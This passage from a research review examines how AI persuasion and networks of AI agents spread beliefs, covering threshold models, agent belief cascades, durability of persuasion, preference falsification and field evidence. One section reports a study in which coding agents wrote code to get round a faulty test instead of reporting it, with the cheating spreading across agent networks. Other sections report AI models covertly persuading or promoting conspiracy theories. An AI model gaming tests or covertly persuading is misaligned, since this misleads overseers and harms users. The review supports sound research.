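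With 10 or 20 zealots, nobody else joins. With 30, every other agent's threshold is met, so all 100 believe. When the zealots then become ordinary agents again, 10 at a time, each sees that everyone else believes and keeps believing too.

| Zealots | Believers while zealots are increasing | Believers while zealots are decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

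Each agent's rule stays the same throughout. With 20 zealots, there can be either 20 or 100 believers, depending only on what happened before.

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a separate curve for keeping a belief, by telling agents that they already held it and how many peers still did. They raised the share of zealots from zero to 40 per cent, then lowered it back to zero. Once the group reached consensus, it stayed there even after the last zealot was gone. The area between the upward and downward paths on a graph was 0.067 for the 22°C claim and 0.252 for the 45°C claim. The hotter forecast needed more zealots to become established, but agents kept it almost as firmly once all their peers accepted it.

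A false weather forecast for Boston would not last this long in real life, because the next day's weather would disprove it. The simulated agents received no new evidence. Peers who had not accepted the claim had "not weighed in", so nobody argued against it. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one cut the share of switched multiple-choice answers from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent. A few vocal sceptics might therefore weaken a consensus that looks permanent in the simulation. Hysteresis could also protect an accurate consensus from a short burst of false claims.

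### When agents argue with one another

Agents on a social network would read arguments as well as see how many others hold a belief. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Each simulation had 18 to 42 agents, connected in the same pattern as a group of real Twitter users. Over ten rounds, one agent argued for a policy statement, and in half the simulations another argued against it. After each round, the researchers estimated how much each of the other agents agreed with the statement.

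With one persuader, average agreement generally moved towards its position. With two opposing persuaders, agents ended up close to the answer the same model gave when it had no contacts. The statements concerned ordinary policies, so the simulations did not test fringe beliefs. If the result also applies to those, adding an opposing persuader might bring a network back towards the accepted account, provided the underlying model accepts that account.

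Agents that were not told to persuade also seemed to pass on influence. When two persuaders competed, each direct message that an agent saw from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.003 to 0.007 towards the sender's position, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent saw about 50 such messages from each side. Messages relayed by other agents were usually associated with smaller shifts, and some with none. These correlations are hard to interpret because the researchers had set each agent's initial view according to its position in the network.

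### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what agents did rather than what they said they believed. Agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were instructed to report such faults and not to write code designed to get round the test. Agents that wrote such code anyway were counted as cheating.

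In one experiment, Vaid varied how many teammates' accepted cheats an agent saw before starting work.

| OpenAI model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheats | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

The first example accounted for most of the effect, so these agents needed little reinforcement. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

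Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of this gap may come from differences between the networks, because honest agents posted warnings in some of them and the programming problem varied. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other.

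Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, the reverse of what Banerjee and Moghaddas found. The experiment was too small to establish the difference, but cheating should spread further in random networks if agents need to see only one example to copy it.

Warnings worked much better early. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20 per cent of them cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82 per cent did so if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

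### Copying is not the same as believing

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may have worked as permission, or the cheat may have shown agents how to pass the test. Under either explanation, an agent could copy the cheat without becoming convinced that cheating is right. Agents working alone also cheated more often after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work.

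A belief should also carry over to new situations. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation ended.

An agent's views can also change without its posts changing. In the belief cascade simulations, only 0.18 per cent of the persuaded agents' messages openly reversed a position, although the researchers estimated much larger shifts in the agents' views.

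Whether an agent truly believes the sedative rumour may make little difference to a resident who takes it for a neighbour.

### Agents on a platform of their own

The laboratory agents had little choice but to respond to their peers, because the prompt showed them their peers' views and required an answer. Agents in a more open setting seem to respond less to one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. Agents hardly changed what they wrote about in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and no lasting leaders emerged. But the study compared the general meaning of posts, so it could have missed an agent adopting one particular claim.

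*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found them more responsive. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in the replies. These findings are better evidence that rewards and tone affect agents than that agents adopt one another's beliefs.

### What carries over to mixed networks

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed people, Grok-4-Fast agents or an equal mixture of both on a grid with 25 positions. Participants read their neighbours' statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. After eight rounds, the variance in opinions was lowest in the mixed network, at 0.20, compared with 0.45 among people alone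 and an average of 0.36 among agents alone.

The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants also predicted what the group would accept, which may differ from what they believed.

In the shape-describing game from the previous section, Chen and colleagues found that agents began with more similar descriptions than people did and changed them less over the 40 rounds. These agents were almost the opposite of the eager adopters in the simulations by Hitz and colleagues. Agents in a mixed network might therefore behave like people with low thresholds, like a committed minority or like residents who will never join, depending on the model and its instructions.

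The invented towns show how much this could matter. Suppose agents make up a share a of a town's members, and G(r) is the share of agents whose threshold is at or below r. Adoption comes to rest where

r = (1 − a)F(r) + aG(r)

If the agents' thresholds average 10 points lower than the residents' and vary just as much, Easton tips when agents make up about 2 per cent of its members, while Weston does not tip until they make up about 38 per cent. Agents that never adopt the rumour would make tipping harder, like the immune residents in the earlier debunking example.

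This calculation assumes that people give an agent's endorsement the same weight as a neighbour's, which the experiments on known AIs make doubtful. It also assumes that agents' thresholds vary as much as people's do. Thousands of agents running the same model with similar instructions could have nearly identical thresholds, so they might all adopt a claim at once or all ignore it.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed groups while holding everything else fixed, because a feature of a network may work differently when people and agents share the network. An experiment on fringe beliefs would also need to vary whether people know which of their contacts are AIs.

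## Do beliefs acquired from an AI last, and do people pass them on?

Most of an AI's effect on political attitudes fades within months, but nobody knows how long people keep a fringe belief that an AI has talked them into. In the only experiment to compare the two, talking people out of a conspiracy theory changed what they would post in public much more than talking people into one. Both findings limit how far an AI could start a belief spreading from person to person, because the people it persuades have to keep the belief and express it before others can pick it up from them. However, people who don't express the belief at first may still do so later.

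### How much of the effect remains

Most experiments on AI persuasion end minutes after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, reports belief changes averaging about 16 points but does not test whether they lasted even a few hours.

A few teams have surveyed their participants again weeks later. In the experiments on 707 British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that American state colleges charge local students. Five weeks later, 57 per cent of its effect remained. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case faded just as much.

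The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader and subject | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.36 points (5-point scale) | 0.21 | 57% |
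| AI, British policies | 5–10 months | 12.9 points (0–100 scale) | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders, British policies | 5–10 months | 7.3 points (0–100 scale) | 0.4 | 5% |

The canvassers' remaining effect could be due to chance. The AI's was small but real, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants who were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not still be doing so months later. But when participants made a new decision about donating to charity after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they chose.

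OpenAI had found little lasting effect in an earlier test of spoken conversations about American party politics. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of 0.8 per cent after one week.

The effects of debunking may last longer than those of persuading someone to believe a conspiracy theory. In the corrected data from the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues still found an effect two months after the conversation. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory will probably go on hearing the accepted account from doctors and newspapers, which could help the change last, while someone who has just adopted one will often hear it contradicted, unless their friends believe it too.

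There is no comparable figure for conspiracy theories that an AI has promoted. In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues corrected the people they had misled before ending their participation. This was the ethical choice, but it means the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### What fading does to a threshold

In the earlier example, a conversation that added 12 points to a resident's belief cut the number of neighbours needed from three to two. Each neighbour added 10 points, so the reduction lasts only while at least 10 of the 12 points remain.

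If the effect fades at a constant rate, it will drop below 10 points after five or six days, based on the month-long follow-up, or after about 11 days, based on the immigration experiment. Unless two neighbours endorse the rumour within that time, the resident will again need endorsements from three.

The effect probably does not fade at a constant rate. At either of those rates, less than 1 per cent of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 per cent did. The experiments used different models and subjects, but the comparison suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The resident's window could therefore be even shorter than five days. Talking to the AI again every few days might extend it, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect the real-world consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI.

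Converts whose belief fades also have less time to persuade others. In the earlier random-network example, each believer stayed influential for five rounds and won over an average of 0.86 other people. A convert who lost interest after two rounds would win over an average of 0.36.

### Correcting what the AI said

False beliefs from an AI are not especially hard to correct, at least straight away. Costello and colleagues told participants in writing that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation.

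In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant whose belief in mind-altering chemicals from aircraft had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

People may have stopped trusting anything an AI had told them. The fourth experiment makes this less likely, because participants whose AI had argued against their theory also had the second conversation, and their belief in it stayed low.

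Even after the correction, people who had heard the false case first believed the theory more than people whose AI had debunked it from the start. The latter group's belief fell by 12 to 13 points in the first two experiments. The false case may have had a lasting effect, but the correction also dealt with particular false claims, while the debunking dealt with the whole theory.

The correction was made under nearly ideal conditions. It came immediately, from the same kind of source as the false claims, and the second AI had access to exactly what the first had said. A resident who hears about the sedative from a chatbot at home gets no immediate correction, and may tell two neighbours before anyone objects. If the AI had misled the resident with true statements, there would also be fewer false claims to rebut.

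Corrections can fade too. In two experiments with nearly 7,000 people, Song, Chae and Groeling (2026), in *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, found that the benefits of fact-checks are often temporary. If a correction fades faster than the false belief, the belief could return. For example, suppose an AI raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2. If 40 per cent of the first effect but only 20 per cent of the second remained after a month, belief would be 1.6 points above its original level. Costello and colleagues did not measure belief again later, so their result can't rule this out.

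### What people were willing to post

The fourth experiment also tested whether people would pass on what they had come to believe. Its 1,272 participants imagined posting publicly on social media about their conspiracy theory. They wrote one post before the conversation and another after it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each, but didn't publish either. Language models judged whether each post argued for or against the theory, and a rating above 50 counted as willingness to share.

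When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. The share willing to post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, none of which was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, that share fell by 20.8 points.

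Even among conversations in which the AI argued for its assigned side, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did, so GPT-5.2's refusal to cooperate does not fully explain the difference. Changes in private belief do not explain it either, because the other three models shifted beliefs about as far in one direction as in the other.

Promotion may still affect posting. Each model promoted theories to only about 160 people, and the results for Claude and Grok narrowly missed statistical significance. An increase of 8 or 9 points would matter if it were real, especially because people who endorse one conspiracy theory in public are much more likely to endorse another soon after.

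### Reputation as an explanation

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation. Someone who privately believes the sedative rumour may not dare to post it, whereas posting that it is false carries little risk. In support of this explanation, debunking changed posting more than promotion did even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side, so some of them apparently became warier of posting without becoming less convinced.

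But fear for their reputation evidently doesn't stop everyone from being willing to post a claim they only half believe. The share of the debunking group willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 points, so at least 23.9% of the group must have been willing before the conversation, when they were all undecided about the theory.

How sharing a conspiracy theory affects someone's reputation probably depends on the audience. Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer found that people expected sharing conspiracy theories to bring them social value. This seems to contradict the reputation argument, but both can be true if people post for different readers. Participants in the fourth experiment imagined a general audience, not a close-knit group that already believed the theory. In such a group, debunking the theory might be riskier than sharing it.

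The posts were also hypothetical. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's stated intentions to share predicted what they actually shared, but much of a rumour's spread happens outside public posts. The resident might say nothing online and still mention the sedative to a sister. None of these experiments tracked whether people who talked to the AI passed a claim on to anyone else.

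People who already agree may be easier to push into action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. An AI could therefore convince people in one conversation and persuade them to speak up in a later one. The evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of ordinary political causes, where signing carries little risk of ridicule.

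### Believers who wait for company

If half of the short-lived converts in the random network never mentioned the rumour, the average number of people each convert won over would fall from 0.36 to 0.18.

When people hide their opposition, it can also surface suddenly. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting a view that one privately rejects. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, the CIA judged Iran an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah was gone. Kuran argued that many Iranians had hidden their opposition while the opposition looked weak, so a small increase in its apparent size could lead far more people to show theirs. *Now out of Never* (1991) makes the same argument about the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

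Kuran's model weighs two things, the rewards of being on a popular side and the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe. Applied to the rumour, a resident endorses it in public when

F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here x is the resident's private belief, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people they expect to endorse the rumour in public. F is the social reward for endorsing the rumour and f is the social reward for rejecting it. Each grows as more people take that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as the resident's public position gets closer to their private belief.

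If all these rewards rise in a straight line at the same rate, the condition becomes

S ≥ 1 − x

A resident who rates the rumour at 40 out of 100 will publicly endorse it once 60 per cent of people do. If an AI raises that rating to 52, 48 per cent will be enough. Private persuasion therefore lowers the threshold for speaking, even before anyone speaks. When reputation counts for twice as much as honesty, a resident endorses the rumour if S ≥ 0.75 − 0.5x, where S is the share of others who endorse it and x is the resident's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a completely convinced resident then waits until a quarter of the others have spoken.

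On a hypothetical street of ten houses, one is empty. The nine residents rate the rumour at 80, 70, 60 and so on down to 0, and follow the first rule. Nobody endorses it, because even the strongest believer is waiting for 20 per cent of the street to do so. Then a newcomer moves into the empty house and tells everyone that the water contains a sedative. Nobody joins in, because the newcomer makes up only 10 per cent of the street.

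Now suppose that conversations with an AI had raised every rating by 10 points before the newcomer arrived.

| Invented street | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average private belief of the nine residents | 40 | 50 |
| Public endorsers before the newcomer arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Public endorsers afterwards | 1 | 10 |

On the street with the AI, the newcomer's 10 per cent is enough for the strongest believer to endorse the rumour. That endorsement brings the total to 20 per cent, which is enough for the next resident, and so on down the street. The last to join privately rates the rumour at only 10. Before the newcomer arrived, nobody could have told the two streets apart just from what residents said.

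The effects of persuasion fade, so timing matters. If the ratings slip back before the newcomer arrives, the newcomer remains the only person endorsing the rumour, but if they slip back after the whole street has endorsed it, people continue to do so because their neighbours do.

The example exaggerates how far the rumour would spread. Like Kuran's model, it makes everybody take a side, whereas a real resident who doubted the rumour could say nothing. Kuran was also writing about political preferences, though Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, describes the idea as covering beliefs as well. Believers in a conspiracy theory risk ridicule, which is a much milder threat than the Shah's secret police, and they can already endorse the theory safely on anonymous forums. There may therefore be fewer hidden believers than there were hidden opponents of the Shah.

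The same process could help a debunking AI. In a community where most people profess a conspiracy theory, doubters have a reason to stay quiet. An AI could increase their number without anyone noticing until one respected member admitted to having doubts.

### How to tell whether hidden believers exist

We can't tell from public silence whether a belief has many hidden believers or none. Accounts given after a surge are little help, because people who join late have good reason to say they believed all along. Kuran warned that revolutions look inevitable in hindsight for a similar reason.

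Researchers would need to measure private belief before any surge. They could use a list experiment, in which half the participants see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus the rumour. Everyone says only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who believe the rumour. If that share rose among people who had discussed the rumour with an AI, while the share endorsing it under their own names stayed flat, hidden belief would be growing.

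This would not show that the believers were waiting for others to endorse the claim before posting about it. The experiment suggested earlier, which varies both the conversation and the number of endorsers, could test that if it also measured private belief and public posting some weeks later. If Kuran's account applies, the conversation should barely increase posting when nobody else endorses the claim, but increase it much more when several people do. If posting barely rose even among people who still believed the claim and saw many others endorsing it, something other than a lack of endorsers would be keeping them quiet.

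## Do the effects appear outside experiments?

People's views hardly changed over eight weeks of everyday use of a chatbot that quietly argued with them. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them had about ten times the effect. The likely reason is that people seldom raise any particular subject with a chatbot. That may protect the public less well against fringe claims, because the people closest to adopting one may also be the most likely to ask about it. Campaigns and propagandists already use AI, but most of the evidence covers how much they produced and how few people responded, rather than whether the material changed anyone's beliefs.

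### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Survey experiments had suggested that the effect would be large. In two experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. But the participants had to talk to the AI about the chosen issue.

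*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) removed that requirement. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its aim. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

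| What participants used | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range. An effect of 0.12 would be a third of the effect of the open conversation.

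The two kinds of persuasion differed in how open they were and how much persuading took place. Openness is unlikely to have helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect on policy views. In *Just the facts*, telling believers in a conspiracy theory that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to the AI's effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points.

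A difference in the amount of persuasion better explains why the covert effect was about 9 per cent of the open one. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. The covert result is what we would expect if nine in every 100 participants had one conversation about the policy during the eight weeks, and each of those conversations worked as well as the open one, with no fading.

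However, some of the effect probably faded. In the earlier experiments on British policies, less than half of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Covert arguments from the first few weeks could have lost much of their effect by the end of the eight weeks of ordinary use, whereas the open conversation came afterward.

The covert chatbot may also have argued more gently to avoid notice. But hidden persuasion can work well when the conversation is already about the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people shopped using a chatbot or a search page. When the chatbot promoted sponsored products, 61.2 per cent of participants chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent using the search page and 26.8 per cent using a chatbot that only listed sponsored products first. Most people who received the promotion did not seem to realise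 what the chatbot was doing. Shoppers want a recommendation and may have no firm opinion to give up, so the result is weak evidence of how easily political views or beliefs would change. But it suggests that secrecy alone did not make Kalla's chatbot ineffective.

### How often people raise a subject

Politics comes up so rarely in records of real conversations with AI that a covert persuader might have to wait a long time for it. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. This included practical matters such as complaints to a government agency and questions about benefits. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they expressed opinions.

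Suppose people each have three conversations a day with a chatbot. Over eight weeks, each person would have 168 conversations, six or seven of them political at Zu's rate. If one in 50 political conversations concerned a particular economic policy, there would be about one conversation on that policy for every eight people. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but at that rate, rare exposure alone would produce an effect roughly as small as Kalla's.

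Zu published these figures in July 2026, but the conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and habits may have changed since. The three collections are also not representative. One came from a free service whose users agreed to have their conversations released, another from a site for comparing models, and the third from conversations that people had chosen to make public. The share of political conversations differed several-fold between platforms and regions.

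Even a small share of conversations can be a large number. Zu cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week. If one message in 10,000 concerned a fringe claim, that would be 1.8 million a week on ChatGPT alone.

Events can change these conversations too. Zu compared Americans' conversations with AI just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Americans did not discuss politics with AI much more often afterwards, but those who did expressed more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change. People who discuss a fringe claim about a disaster or an election might likewise be more committed to it just after the event, and express more opinions that a sycophantic chatbot would agree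 with.

### People who go looking for a fringe claim

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about elections, where every vote counts the same, but a weaker one about fringe beliefs, which can depend on a few unusually receptive people.

A resident who has felt drowsy for a week might ask a chatbot about the sedative every evening, while one with no interest in the water company will probably never mention it. The drowsy resident is less like Kalla's typical participant than like the people in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it at length. For people like that, the laboratory results may predict a chatbot's effect better than the field result does.

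Such a group may not show up in an average. Suppose 2 per cent of Easton's residents ask an AI about the sedative, and the AI turns a quarter of them into lasting believers. A survey of the whole town would find that belief had risen by half a percentage point, which could be mistaken for no effect. Yet converting 0.4 per cent of residents, chosen at random, was enough to tip Easton. The people who ask are not a random sample, though. Converting them will do less to spread the rumour if they would have believed it anyway, or if most of the people they know already believe it.

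Self-selection can help a debunker just as much as someone spreading a rumour. The main difficulty in stopping a rumour early is reaching receptive residents, and people who ask a chatbot about it identify themselves. Whether the extra exposure spreads the belief or contains it depends on the chatbot's answer.

People can choose their chatbot, however, and may prefer one that takes their side. In the conspiracy theory experiments, participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it promoted their theory than when it debunked it, and came away trusting AI more. Costello and colleagues assigned the AI's side at random, so these ratings don't just reflect convinced people picking an agreeable chatbot. Nobody tested whether participants would come back for another conversation. If people returned more often to a chatbot that promoted their theory, promotion could have a larger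 effect over time than debunking, even though a single conversation moves belief about as far in either direction.

### Getting people to listen

Anyone who wants to persuade people who haven't asked must first get their attention. Chen and colleagues, who tested a chatbot on immigration policy, divide persuasion into two steps, which the political scientist John Zaller called "receive" and "accept". Experiments usually guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

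Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television advertising more easily than more chatbot conversations. They expected this to change as more people used chatbots. Their estimate is for ordinary policies, and persuading someone of a claim their friends ridicule could cost far more.

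Few people seem eager to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9 per cent) were willing to. Those who do may not talk for long enough to be persuaded. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. They add that people who would never agree to such a conversation might also respond to it differently.

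Attention to politics is also very uneven. PsyPost's *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief fleeting bursts* describes research in which political content took up almost none of most people's screen time, but 10 to 12 per cent of it for a few.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that differences in reach usually matter more than differences in persuasive power. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. For example, a message that reaches 100,000 people and persuades 1 per cent of them changes 1,000 minds, while one that reaches 1,000 people and persuades 3 per cent changes 30.

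This arithmetic counts every exposure equally, which suits advertising better than complex contagion. If people need several endorsers before they adopt a belief, persuading 30 members of one close community could do more to spread a fringe one than persuading 30 strangers in different countries. An AI still has to reach people before it can supply a missing endorsement.

### The 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the American midterm elections used chatbots to text with voters. One candidate who used them, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and they record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

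In the one case with published figures, a campaign got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long exchanges. Even if an AI persuaded everyone who stayed for an hour, it would win over at most about one targeted voter in 300.

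Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and Republicans lost badly.

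This is good evidence against a very large effect but doesn't rule out a small one. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain from AI. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. And an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of conversations.

None of these figures measures belief. The spending shows how much content campaigns produced, the reply rate shows how many people engaged with it, and the election result reflects everything that influenced voters. To isolate the effect of the texts, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters received them and later survey both groups, including recipients who never replied.

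### Influence operations

Propagandists have had similar trouble finding an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

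Those fake replies were meant to look like a crowd. In the model of Easton, artificial endorsers tip the town once they make up 0.4 per cent of the voices that residents hear. Fake accounts that talk only to one another don't count toward that share, however much they post, because residents never hear them. The operations therefore failed before reaching the stage that the model describes, so they don't show how people would respond to a fake crowd that did reach them.

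The operations in that first report also predate the models that have beaten expert persuaders. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy campaigns are probably easier to catch than careful ones, so the published cases may make influence operations look less effective than they are.

In newer cases, evidence of activity is much easier to find than evidence of persuasion. Tadepalli describes how the Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts posting against American export controls and in favour of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody surveyed the people who read the posts.

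### Has laboratory power become influence?

Several writers who reviewed this evidence in late 2026 were sceptical. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, since participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting an established view is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit beneficial uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as harmful ones.

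Linch (2026) is less certain in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, deceiving people and influencing the public at large. Giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, Linch guesses that AI is more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional by that standard. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a much narrower skill, so this doesn't directly contradict their results.

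Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They think most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. They see greater danger in AI making propaganda and surveillance cheaper for less capable groups, and in governments building their preferred story into the models.

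A government or company that did this would not have to compete for attention, since people would already be using the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about AI companies, which can choose the positions their models argue for. Kalla's covert chatbot is the closest test of such a bias, and it had almost no effect on opinions about one policy over eight weeks. A bias that covered many subjects and lasted for years might have a larger effect, though it would still change people's opinions on a subject only if they discussed that subject with the chatbot.

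There are three main reasons to doubt that the absence of visible effects settles the matter. The first is that experiments may underestimate how persuasive AI can be without restraints. Linch compares an OpenAI test, in which hired raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, with the secret Zurich experiment on Reddit, where AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile for changing users' views. The Zurich accounts lied about who they were, which researchers normally can't allow. But the two percentiles come from different measures, and both concern how persuasive an AI can be once it has an audience, while the sceptics think the main obstacle is getting one.

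Effects might also be concentrated in a few people. A few thousand new believers in a conspiracy theory would not show up in a national election result, and they might not show up online either if they kept the belief to themselves. Concentrated effects are harder to dismiss, especially given the reports of delusions among heavy chatbot users.

Finally, the effects may appear later. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as chatbots spread, and campaigns have only begun to use them to talk with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. But greater use alone would not remove the bottleneck. If someone talked to chatbots twice as often but still never mentioned the water company, a covert persuader would have no more chances to influence them than before.

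The sceptics have the better case on mass political persuasion so far. But their evidence concerns voters and the general public, so it is much less informative about the small group of people who are already curious about a fringe claim.

### Correction in everyday use

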